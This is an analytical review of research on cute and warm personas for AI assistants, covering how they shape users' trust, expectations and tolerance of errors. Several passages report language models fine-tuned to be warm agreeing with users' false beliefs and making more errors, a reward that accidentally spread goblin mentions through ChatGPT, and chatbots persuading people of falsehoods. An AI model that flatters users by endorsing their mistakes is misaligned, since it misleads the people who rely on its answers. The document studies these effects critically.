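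In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels*, Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues (2025) asked 47 participants in Berlin and Lippstadt, Germany, 30 questions about their physical and mental health. The participants had something to lose, because they gave real information. Six characters on a screen took turns reading the questions aloud, five each. Two were doctors, a woman and a man in medical clothes, with "Dr." in their names. A man and a woman wore casual clothes, another woman dressed as a goth, and the sixth was a beaver with a man's voice. After each set, participants rated the character from 1 to 5 on measures that included how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with it.

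Participants could skip questions, so a difference in how many they skipped with the beaver and with the doctors would have been evidence of how a character affects what people disclose. Ashrafi and colleagues instead analyzed the ratings and which character people liked best, so their results concern what people said about sharing information. Participants also knew they were in a university study overseen by an ethics committee, which may have made them trust every character more than they would trust an app.

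### Warmth and competence

In the health study, people gave the beaver the lowest scores overall, and rated it and the goth as the least competent of the six characters. The doctors scored highest for competence, averaging 3.94 and 3.87, while the man in casual clothes scored 3.13. When people chose the character they would prefer for this kind of questionnaire, 28 chose a doctor, 14 chose a person in casual clothes, two chose the beaver and nobody chose the goth.

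This is weak evidence that cuteness makes an assistant seem less competent. Ashrafi and colleagues never asked whether the beaver was cute. They also left it out of their tests of statistical significance, which compared only the doctors and the people in casual clothes. The beaver differed from the doctors in species, clothes and title, and any of these could have lowered its score. The goth, who was neither an animal nor obviously cute, scored about as badly. Both may have scored low because they seemed out of place in a medical setting.

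Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that competence mattered most when people chose a favorite character. Participants gave their favorite an average of 4.02 for competence but only 3.51 for warmth. If people feel the same about an agent that handles their mail or money, a cute character may make it seem warmer, which matters less to them than competence.

Other results suggest that cuteness does not always make something seem less able. Xu and colleagues' cute tourism mascots did not seem less competent in either study. In *Adorable interactions*, people who found a speaker cuter also expected it to perform better. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because earlier work had linked cuteness to lower expectations. They think people may have become more involved with the speaker because they saw a long video instead of a picture, but they did not test this.

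The kind of cuteness may matter as well. *Cuteness conquest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with made-up brands on pages designed to look like Weibo, a Chinese social network. In the first, 240 people saw a coffee company's page in a baby-like version with affectionate language, a whimsical version with jokes and quirky pictures, or a plain version. They then rated their personal connection with the brand from 1 to 7. In this experiment, both kinds of cuteness helped about equally, with averages of 4.99 for the baby-like page and 5.08 for the whimsical one, compared with 4.60 for the plain page.

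The second experiment, with 321 people, compared a honey company that presented itself as natural and sincere with a smartphone company that presented itself as innovative. People rated the honey company better when its page was baby-like (5.49) than when it was whimsical (5.21), but they rated the smartphone company better when its page was whimsical (5.33) than when it was baby-like (4.99). Wang and colleagues found the same pattern among 503 people with a towel company and an electric car company, though the differences were only about 0.15 points. They argue that baby-like cuteness suits a brand people see as warm because it invites care, while whimsical cuteness suits a brand people see as competent because humor suggests cleverness.

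Before the third experiment, participants wrote about a time when others had either excluded or included them. Wang and colleagues report that the match between brand and cuteness mattered more to those who had written about exclusion. This would be important for AI companions, whose users may be lonely, but the statistics don't support it. The paper gives an F statistic of 2.59 with a probability of 0.036. With a sample of that size, the probability should be about 0.11, which is too high by the usual standard to rule out chance.

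The experiments do not show whether cuteness makes a competent brand seem less competent. Wang and colleagues used the product and its description to make the brand seem competent, then measured how much people liked it. The second and third experiments had no plain page for comparison, so both kinds of cuteness may have made the smartphone company seem less competent, with the whimsical kind having a smaller effect. The warm and competent brands also sold different products, so people may just think that jokes go better with phones than with honey.

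If the pattern carries over to AI agents, a blob in a beret would suit an office-work agent better than a character with rosy cheeks, as long as users think of the agent mainly as capable. Users who mostly want company might prefer the rosy-cheeked character. In either case, the expected difference is about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, measured after a brief look at a page.

Cuteness seems to increase warmth modestly. The gain was about 0.1 points when Chen and Jia altered robots' faces, and between 0.4 and 0.5 points in feelings of connection when Wang and colleagues replaced a plain page with a cute one. The evidence does not show that cuteness generally lowers perceived competence. It seems most likely to do so when a cute character competes with one that looks qualified for the job, or when baby-like features don't suit a product that people buy for its ability. A small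 gain in warmth could still matter to a company with millions of new users, because it only has to change the decisions of those who were already close to granting access.

Even looks that aren't cute can mislead people about competence. All six characters in the health study did the same work, reading five questions aloud, so the doctors' higher scores came from their appearance and titles. Some of OpenAI's Dots wear glasses or a bow tie. If these accessories work as the medical clothes did, they could make users overestimate what an agent can do, while its cuteness makes them a little surer that it means well.

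## How cuteness changes expectations and the response to errors

People judge a mistake partly by what they had expected. A wrong answer is more alarming from a doctor than from a small child. A cute character could therefore affect trust in an assistant by changing what users expect of it and, later, how they react to its mistakes. These two effects can work against each other. Low expectations give users a reason to check the assistant's work, but users who easily forgive its mistakes may stop checking.

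### A toddler and an executive with the same skills

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, described the same travel-booking bot differently to four groups of participants before they used it. They told each group that the bot was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A fifth group got no description. Earlier raters had judged the toddler and the teenager to be low in competence and the other two high.

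Each participant then exchanged messages with the bot to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. Khadpe and colleagues had hired five customer-support workers to play the bot. The workers used a fixed list of hotels and flights and did not know which description a participant had seen, so the service was about equally good in every group. After the researchers removed 13 people who suspected the bot was a person, 140 participants remained.

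Before the chat, people who had read a description of the bot as a toddler or a teenager expected it to be harder to use. They rated its expected usability at 2.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.10 among people told to expect an executive or a professional and 2.99 among those given no description. After the chat, the toddler and teenager bots were rated more usable than the executive and professional ones, averaging 4.02 against 3.58. People who had expected less were also more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 against 3.42).

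Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, the idea that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. People are pleasantly surprised when a bot described as a toddler finds a good hotel, and disappointed when one described as an executive can't answer a question. Describing the bot as warm did not change how usable people found it, but they were keener to cooperate with it and spent about four minutes longer with it.

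A second experiment, with about twenty people in each group, compared five descriptions of the bot, from a toddler to a trained professional. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional. Results for the middle schooler, young student and recent graduate did not differ reliably from those for the professional. If on-screen characters work the same way, one that looks only a little young may not lower expectations enough to matter.

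The toddler description also put people off. In a third experiment, 80 people read one of the four original descriptions and, without using the service, rated how likely they were to try it. The toddler scored 1.63 and the professional 3.35. People also expected to be less cooperative with the toddler and less tolerant of its errors, with a combined score of 1.65 against 3.40 for the professional.

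A company that wants new users therefore has good reason not to present its agent as a beginner. Meta's advertisements show rosy-cheeked Jolly as a fitness assistant and a shopping helper, combining a childlike face with a claim of competence. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent image and then lowering their expectations once they start, for instance by having the agent introduce itself as a trainee. That could help a company keep its users, but new users would need the modest description before they decide what the agent can access.

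It is uncertain how much of this applies to cute characters. The descriptions were only verbal, and Khadpe and colleagues name Clippy as an example of the visual kind, which still needs study. The word "toddler" also implies limited ability, which round cheeks may not. Raters found the toddler slightly less warm than the professional (3.36 against 3.62), so its later success probably had little to do with charm. In *Adorable interactions*, the survey about smart speakers, people who found a speaker cuter expected it to perform better. A childlike character may lower expectations if people assume its abilities are childlike too, but they may just think it looks nice.

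Low expectations were also wrong in this experiment, because a capable person was doing the bot's work. The toddler description made people trust the bot too little at first. It still affected their judgment after they had seen the work, since they rated the same service higher than people who had expected an executive did. With an unreliable agent, low expectations would be accurate and protect the user. Khadpe and colleagues did not test that, because they never varied the bot's performance.

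### Softer reactions to a failure

*Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments with AI assistants for travel and hotels. A cute appearance, a cute voice and a cute way of speaking each made customers more tolerant when the assistant failed. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the tenderness people felt towards the assistant and their expectations of its performance. The effect also depended on how severe the failure was and whether the customer was short of time.

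*Research on the Influence of Cuteness Design of Service Robot* (Chen, Ma and Lu, 2022) reports two smaller experiments on robot errors. In the first, 91 people, nearly all of them young adults, imagined checking in at a hotel where a robot needed several attempts to read their identity card. Those who saw a picture of a cuter robot were more tolerant (4.36 against 3.76) and felt more empathy for it (3.86 against 3.04). In the second, 87 people imagined asking a robot to recommend a local dish and not being understood. Cute speech raised tolerance from 3.74 to 4.56, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to empathy.

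Chen and colleagues also asked participants how severe the failure was, to check that both groups had the same failure in mind. The ratings did not differ significantly in either experiment. But people who read the cute speech rated the severity at 4.11, compared with 4.67 for those who read the plain speech. If cuteness had no effect, a gap that large would occur only 6.6% of the time. A larger study might have shown that a cute robot makes the failure itself seem less severe. An earlier experiment by Cheng, Qiu and Pang, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that cute characters made software errors seem less severe.

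A robot that fails to recommend a dish does little harm, so more serious failures are a better guide to agents that handle money. *Calming the customers by AI* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, *Electronic Markets*, 2022) tested chatbots that acted cute, in either a whimsical or a baby-like way, after a product or service had failed. Both styles soothed customers' negative emotions, but less so when the failure was severe. Severity weakened the effect of the baby-like style less than that of the whimsical one.

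This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that charm matters less when the stakes are higher. But people can only respond to the severity they see. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong month, the mistake may seem minor until the traveller arrives at the hotel. A user who forgives it before then may not check the other bookings.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the whimsical style worked better for customers who were anxious about technology, while the baby-like style worked better for those who were not. If the same is true of agents, the berets and bow ties on OpenAI's Dots may calm the most worried users after an error better than Jolly's cheeks. The whimsical style worked better on men and the baby-like style on women, so a character's average effect may not predict its effect on an individual user well.

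Jokes may be riskier than other kinds of whimsy. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) describe an online experiment they have designed, in which a simulated warehouse robot makes a minor or serious error and then apologises with or without humour. Their hypothesis, which they have not yet tested, is that a humorous apology restores more trust than a plain one after a minor error, but loses this advantage or even does harm after a serious one.

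A character can make people more tolerant of an AI's failures by being likeable, even if it isn't cute. In three experiments with 526 people, *Helpful or harmful?* (2025) found that tolerance of an AI agent's failures first rose as the agent became more human-like and then fell. How likeable people found the agent partly explained this pattern, which was weaker when the failure was severe. So people may forgive cute assistants partly because they find them likeable, rather than because they are cute. To test this, researchers would need to compare a cute character with an equally likeable plain one.

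Yao, Kuai and Jiang (2023), in *Effects of the anthropomorphic image of intelligent customer service avatars*, found that a failure disappointed customers more when the service's human-like character looked competent than when it looked warm. Whether the character looked competent or warm had less effect on people's willingness to continue using the service when the character was a cartoon. After a failure, customers might therefore be more willing to keep using a service represented by a Dot in glasses than one represented by a realistic figure in a suit.

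### When the machine acts alone

The assistants in these experiments mostly answered requests. An experiment with cars suggests that people may be less forgiving of an agent that acts by itself. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and Lukas (2024) had people read a newspaper report about a car that collided with a cyclist, who suffered minor injuries. Some saw a car with an ordinary front, and others saw one with a baby face, made by enlarging the headlights and shrinking the grille. The car either needed a driver ready to take over or drove entirely by itself.

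In the second of their three experiments, Messer and colleagues asked 146 people to rate how responsible the car was for the accident, from 1 to 7. The baby-faced car averaged 3.47 when it needed a driver and 6.00 when it drove itself. The autonomous cars of both designs together averaged 6.37, so the ordinary one must have scored higher than that, and people still blamed the baby-faced one less. The baby face lost much of its advantage when the car was autonomous but did not become a disadvantage, so this experiment supports a milder claim than the researchers' conclusion that a baby face backfires on a fully autonomous car.

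The third experiment, with 258 people, suggests why. When the car needed a driver, a baby face made it seem more benevolent but did not reliably change how able it seemed. When the car was autonomous, the baby face made it seem less able, and people put more responsibility on cars they thought less able. People need a machine that acts alone to be competent, so a baby face may look out of place on it.

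An agent that sends mail while its user sleeps is more like the autonomous car than the hotel robot. If the result carries over, a baby-like character would earn an agent less forgiveness as its user gives it more freedom, which would help limit overtrust. But the participants were strangers reading about a crash, and a user who has chosen, named and dressed an agent may be more forgiving.

### An illustration with emails and bookings

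Whether being less wary helps a user depends on what the user believed beforehand. In a made-up example, an assistant makes a mistake in 5% of the emails it writes and 40% of the bookings it makes. The user can check any item before it goes out. A check takes 1 unit of time and effort and catches every error. An uncaught error is as bad for the user as spending 5 units.

The expected loss from an unchecked item is 5 times its probability of error. Checking is therefore worthwhile when that probability is above 20%, because 5 × 0.20 = 1, the loss from checking. At the true error rates, the expected loss is 0.25 for an unchecked email and 2 for an unchecked booking, so the best policy is to check every booking and no emails. But users act on their own estimates of these rates, which may be wrong.

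Suppose a calm user believes the assistant gets 15% of emails and 30% of bookings wrong. Both estimates are wrong, but they fall on the correct sides of the 20% threshold for checking, so this user checks only the bookings. A fearful user believes the rates are 30% and 55%, and checks everything. The company then adds a mascot that lowers each user's estimates by 12 percentage points.

| User | Believed error rate, emails | Believed error rate, bookings | What the user checks | Cost per email | Cost per booking |
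|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, without the mascot | 15% | 30% | Bookings | 0.25 | 1 |
| Calm, with the mascot | 3% | 18% | Nothing | 0.25 | 2 |
| Fearful, without the mascot | 30% | 55% | Emails and bookings | 1 | 1 |
| Fearful, with the mascot | 18% | 43% | Bookings | 0.25 | 1 |

The calm user stops checking bookings, and the expected loss per booking doubles from 1 to 2. The fearful user stops checking emails, and the expected loss per email falls from 1 to 0.25. The same mascot on the same assistant harmed the calm user by removing warranted fear and helped the fearful user by removing excessive fear.

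A company that tested this mascot could easily miss the difference, because both users would say they trusted the assistant more and both would check its work less. The company would have to count the errors each user failed to catch to see that one of them was worse off.

### A face that never changes

The mascot didn't help either user judge how much riskier bookings were than emails. The true gap was 35 points, but the calm user put it at 15 and the fearful user at 25, both before and after the mascot appeared. A face that looks the same whatever the assistant is doing can shift the level of a user's trust, but it can't improve resolution, which is how well that trust matches what the assistant does well or badly.

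Probability theory gives a reason for this. To work out the odds that a draft contains an error, a careful user would start with the odds for that kind of task and adjust them for any new evidence. The adjustment is a ratio:

odds of an error after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if there is an error ÷ chance of seeing it if there is none)

A mascot that smiles over every draft is certain to appear whether the draft is wrong or right. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1, so the smile shouldn't change the user's odds that the draft is wrong. If it does, the user has reacted to something that carries no information about the draft. A character that showed uncertainty more often over wrong drafts than over right ones would have a ratio above 1, so it could help the user spot errors.

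A good mascot could help someone choose between two products if it were evidence of a careful company and if careful companies made better assistants. It would still not help them decide which of an assistant's bookings to check.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) names the two ways of going wrong. Reliance loss comes from relying on an AI too much or too little overall. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell the cases where the AI does better from those where the human does. In the illustration, with ten emails and ten bookings, the best policy has a loss of 12.5. The calm user with the mascot checks nothing and has a loss of 22.5, and the extra 10 is all reliance loss.

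Someone who checks every second item, whatever it is, checks ten items out of twenty. That is as many as the best policy requires, but five of them are emails. The total cost is 21.25, and the extra 8.75 is all discrimination loss. A mascot could make this person check more items or fewer, but it would not help them see that they should skip the emails and check the bookings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes this skill central to its definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell an AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference.

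The fearful user in the table ended up with the best policy only because they already knew that bookings were riskier. Suppose another fearful user believes that the assistant gets 30% of all tasks wrong. The mascot lowers that estimate to 18%, and this user stops checking altogether. They now lose 0.75 less on each email and 1 more on each booking. If they have equal numbers of both, the mascot leaves them worse off. It helps such a user only if they have more than four emails for every three bookings, as most people do.

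The illustration also depends on a mascot lowering every estimate by the same amount, which it might not do. In the service-robot research by Guo and colleagues, cuteness mattered for entertainment but not for functional services. If cuteness also didn't change people's beliefs about bookings, the calm user would keep checking each booking. But enjoyable tasks are not always safer than functional ones. Booking a holiday is enjoyable, but a mistake can be expensive, while sorting newsletters is functional and nearly harmless.

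### Errors that don't count

Experience ought to correct these mistakes. A user who checks twenty bookings will find about eight errors, or 40%, and should see that bookings need checking. But this works only if the user counts every error. Someone who is fond of the assistant might excuse five of the eight, perhaps because the website was slow, the request was unclear or the assistant seemed to be trying hard. The user then counts only three errors in twenty bookings, or 15%, which is below the 20% at which checking is worthwhile, and stops checking.

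Bad luck can also mislead a user, but rarely by this much. An assistant that gets 40% of bookings wrong would make three or fewer errors in twenty bookings less than 2% of the time. A user who has stopped checking also loses the easiest way to catch the next error, and will learn of it only after it has done damage.

Disregarding errors also harms resolution, whereas a constant shift does not. If the user disregards the same share of errors in emails, the 5% error rate will seem to be about 2%, and the difference between the two tasks will seem to be 13 percentage points instead of 35. Forgiveness does the most harm on tasks the assistant does badly, and little on tasks where it makes few errors.

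The closest evidence that people treat errors this way comes from research on human-like chatbots. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that a minor error seems more normal when a chatbot seems more human, because people expect humans to make mistakes. Two experiments generally supported this. People who found the chatbot more human-like were less likely to look for the cause of an error, and the error reduced their satisfaction less. A user who doesn't ask why a booking went wrong may never find out that the assistant often confuses dates.

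A cute persona usually has some human-like features, so it might have the same effect. But Brendel and colleagues studied how human a chatbot seemed rather than how cute it was, and their result concerns minor errors.

Trust can also recover from errors without a cute character. In one part of *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a robot designed to help with bathing. Their ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell when it began to make mistakes, but had almost recovered by the next set of ratings, even though the mistakes continued. The cause is unclear, but the paper suggests that people may not have thought the errors severe. If people get used to errors this easily, a cute character might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

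Forgiving an assistant's error can also help the user, as long as they remember the mistake. An assistant that gets only 5% of emails wrong still has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first twenty. If a cute character keeps a nervous user from deleting the assistant after an early mistake, they could see that it gets most emails right.

It has not been proved that people who forgive a cute assistant's errors also underestimate how often it will make them. The experiments on cute assistants measured tolerance, empathy and how upset customers were, but not how often people expected the assistant to fail in the future. People can forgive an error and still expect another, as when parents forgive a toddler for spilling milk but don't let the toddler carry the jug.

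Researchers could test whether cuteness changes how many errors people expect or only how they react to them. Each person would check twenty bookings made by either a cute assistant or a plain one, with the same eight errors in both sets. The researchers would then ask how many errors the person expected in the next twenty bookings, and count how many of those bookings the person checked. If people were kinder to the cute assistant but still expected about eight errors, its charm would have spared them some annoyance without impairing their judgment. If they expected three, they would probably miss errors like the ones they had already seen it make.

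## Cuteness in the assistant's speech and character

An experiment in which a cute assistant and a plain one make the same eight errors is realistic only if the cuteness is limited to the picture. The assistant's language model gives the same answers whether the screen shows a round blob or a plain square. But to make the assistant sound cute as well, a company has to change the model's instructions or the model itself. This may also change the answers, so the cute assistant might make more or fewer than eight errors.

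A cute picture can affect trust calibration only by changing how much users trust the assistant. The way an assistant speaks can also change what it is able to do, and a cute manner may make it less reliable while making users trust it more.

### Instructions and training

Companies have two main ways to give a model a particular manner. One is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. A line such as "You are Pip, a cheerful little helper" can affect every reply, but it doesn't change the model itself, so deleting the line removes the persona. The model predicts what text should come next based on everything it has been given, so a line about cheerfulness may change more than the tone.

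The other way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Developers collect replies in the style they want and adjust the model's internal numbers until it tends to write like that. They can also let the model write its own replies and reward the ones they prefer. The model then uses the style without being instructed to, and may do so in conversations unlike any in its training.

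OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a playful manner spread. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI instructed in a system prompt to be a playful and wise mentor that didn't take itself too seriously. OpenAI also rewarded this style in training, without noticing that it was giving higher rewards to replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

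During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy prompt as in replies written with it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and also mentioned goblins often, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex not to mention them.

A stray mention of a goblin does little harm, but a habit of agreeing with the user would do more. That habit could also affect people who had chosen a plain assistant because they didn't want a character. OpenAI did not report whether Nerdy made more factual mistakes than other personalities.

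### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most thorough test of a friendly manner in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer than the originals.

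Ibrahim and colleagues tested both versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, using questions with answers they could check. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models got 8.6 percentage points more wrong on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.)

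*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models will confirm that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

The team then added a sentence to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. The gap between the warm and original models depended on which kind of sentence they added.

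| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much depended on the answer | 7.4 |
| Closeness, superiority or deference to the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference only | 5.2 |
| Happiness, sadness or anger | 8.9 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |

The original models also made more errors when users expressed false beliefs, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with the user's mistake. When a message contained both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

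Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether warmth was the cause. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So the conversations and the training procedure do not explain the damage. But the cold replies were also more direct, which may have protected accuracy as much as the lack of warmth did.

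Shorter replies weren't the main cause either. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after allowing for length. They also hadn't become less capable in general. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on such tests could easily miss the increase in errors.

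Finally, the team left three original models unchanged and told them in a system prompt to be warm. This also tended to cause errors, though fewer and less consistently than fine-tuning did. The largest drops in accuracy were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, both on questions where the user had stated a false belief.

The rewritten replies were supposed to keep every fact, so the models probably did not learn falsehoods from them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn this from human writing. Another possibility is that people who rate models' replies during earlier training prefer warm ones to correct ones. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

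Suppose a user's trust in the original model is exactly right, and the company replaces that model with the warm version. The same level of trust is now too high by about 7 points, and by about 12 when the user writes in a sad mood. If the warmer tone also makes them trust the assistant more, the overtrust grows. Resolution probably suffers too, because few people would expect an assistant's medical knowledge to depend on whether they had mentioned feeling sad.

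### Playful and childlike characters

Warmth and cuteness are different traits. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for rewriting the replies, which call for empathy, reassurance and "we" but forbid emojis and discourage "Oh" and chatty greetings. A hospice nurse could talk like this without being cute, and a very cute cartoon gremlin could tell users they were wrong. The results on warmth therefore apply to a cute assistant to the extent that it also comforts people and validates their feelings. A baby-like character with a soothing manner probably has a higher risk of being unreliable than a whimsical one that teases its user.

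No published experiment seems to have measured how a kawaii persona affects a model's accuracy, but *Principled Personas* (2025) did test persona details that should make no difference to a task. Telling a model to act as an expert often helped or did no harm, but irrelevant details such as a name or a color often made it perform worse, even with the largest models. OpenAI's Dots have names and colors, which could affect the answers if they are part of the model's instructions, but not if they only appear on the screen.

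A childlike persona seems to have little effect on a model's ability. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), researchers told six models to answer as Norwegian fifth-graders, hoping to imitate children who were still learning to read well. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5% of the answers right, compared with 68.7% for real pupils. The persona may have lowered the models' scores by a percentage point or two.

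An assistant that talks like a small child may still be very capable. A user who judged it by its manner would trust it too little on the tasks it does well, much as people expected little of the travel bot that Khadpe and colleagues described as a toddler. The user could also trust it too much, because they may not realize that an agent with a childlike voice and an adult's reading ability can write a convincing email to their bank.

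Cute assistants are usually agreeable, and one result hints that a less agreeable character might be more accurate. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) gave models various personalities and had them judge how relevant texts were. Models with low agreeableness matched human judgments better than the same models with no assigned personality. The reason is unknown, and judging relevance is a narrow task, but the result is consistent with the work on warmth.

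### How sure the assistant sounds

A user who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds, and a persona can change that confidence without changing the answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that three models gave higher estimates of performance for expert personas and lower ones for laypeople, while their actual accuracy stayed about the same. If the same is true of characters, Dot might sound more confident wearing glasses than wearing a party hat, but be wrong just as often.

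Naming a trait in the prompt may not change how confident a model says it is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared "You are a confident GPT" with "You are a cautious GPT" and found almost no difference in stated confidence, although the models it tested are long out of date. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, personas high in neuroticism or low in conscientiousness were less overconfident than others. An anxious little character that keeps apologising might therefore express less certainty than a cheerful one. But constant worry, like a mascot's constant smile, wouldn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones.

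Results like these may also fail to carry over from one product to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the model's preference between two answers shifted. They then used the pattern of how training had changed each detail's effect in one model to predict the changes in another, adjusting only the pattern's overall strength. In 40 of 42 attempts, this predicted worse than assuming that training had changed every effect by the same factor. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful.

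Zhou and colleagues studied small models and used questions about opinions and decisions, so they did not measure accuracy. Still, a company that wants to know how a character affects its assistant should test the character in that assistant, and test it again after changing the wording or the model.

### Cute voices

A voice can be cute, just as a face or a way of writing can. Seaborn and colleagues have proposed a preliminary model of what makes the voices of video-game characters kawaii. Wang and Seaborn's review connects this work with girlishness and human-likeness, which researchers have also linked to kawaii looks. So a company that asks for a cute voice may get a girlish one, and listeners may then apply their assumptions about girls and their abilities to the assistant.

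The model of kawaii voices covers what listeners find cute, but doesn't establish whether they believe a cute voice more. The nearest evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who found that a cute voice made customers more tolerant of an assistant's failure.

If software reads out a finished text, the voice can't affect the accuracy of the words, but it may affect how people hear them. Users can reread a written "I think", but they might miss it when a bright, fast voice says it. Some assistants generate speech directly, without writing a text first, and for those a cute voice might also change the answers. Both possibilities need testing.

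### Letting users choose

Products such as Muse let users decide how their assistant communicates. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use that choice. Sixty participants each had three conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, one about a stressful deadline, one about a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and one about a difficult team at work or school. Before each conversation, they set eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. They could move one slider after each exchange, and the system wrote the new settings into the prompt.

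Participants' trust averaged 3.57 before the study and 3.85 afterwards, but the study can't establish that people trust an assistant more when they have shaped its personality. The first score measured trust in automated agents in general, and the second measured trust in this chatbot. No group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, so an hour of pleasant conversation with GPT-4.1 might have had the same effect without any sliders. A quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders made little difference.

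In all three conversations, participants put the most weight on serviceability, or being useful. When they talked about the nightmare, most settled on a chatbot that was also high in decency, engagement and depth, which the researchers call a supportive partner. One participant compared it to a trusted friend.

People may want a supportive manner most when it is riskiest. Someone who is upset has good reason to turn up the kindness, but the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study made their largest share of extra errors when users were sad. The sliders work through a prompt, though, and prompting did less damage than fine-tuning in that study. None of the three conversations had a right answer, so nobody could check whether the added trust was deserved. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues themselves warn that human-like assistants can attract misplaced trust.

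### Assistants as fictional characters

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that people are so comfortable with assistants that have personalities because they relate to them as they do to characters in books and films, according to the university's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*. People enjoy a chatbot's company and may confide in it, but they switch it off without guilt and don't worry that it is bored while they are away. This makes sense if they are only pretending that it has a mind.

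The pretence differs from reading a novel. According to the abstract of Roberts' paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, these fictions are interactive, involve the user personally and can mix the real world with the imaginary. A chatbot can, for example, discuss this morning's news as well as its own supposed feelings. Roberts worries that such characters "may seem friendly and convincing, even if they are unreliable", and so may persuade people of things that are false or unethical.

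*Cute AI mascots* (2026), a bdnews24 news article, applies this warning to Muse and Dots and contrasts them with Apple's new Siri, which the company's chief executive described as "not designed to be your friend". But Roberts' argument is about conversation, so it applies even to a chatbot with no face. A cute face adds to the danger only if it makes the pretence more appealing.

Chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. It is less clear that friendliness makes them persuasive. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) describes a study of 19 models and nearly 80,000 people, in which chatbots became far more persuasive when they gave more information, which requires no charm.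 They also became less accurate, with one model's accuracy falling from 78% to 62%.

Charm might still help by keeping people in the conversation. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that the researchers think AI persuades best through long exchanges full of dense argument, which are hard to bring about outside an experiment. People may talk longer with a character they enjoy, and so hear more of its arguments, good or bad.

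Roberts' argument itself is also open to the objection that people who enjoy fiction normally know what not to believe. Readers can love Winnie-the-Pooh without taking his advice on what to eat. If users really treated a cute assistant as a fictional character, its cuteness should make them believe it less than they would a plain program.

The best reply is that people pretend about the character, not the information. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe, but argues that people can gain real knowledge from it, and compares this with how they learn from scientific instruments. Someone who paints a smile on a thermometer and pretends it is happy can still read the temperature correctly. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction is useful but argues that it doesn't settle the ethical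 concerns. People who know they are pretending about the character can still believe a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

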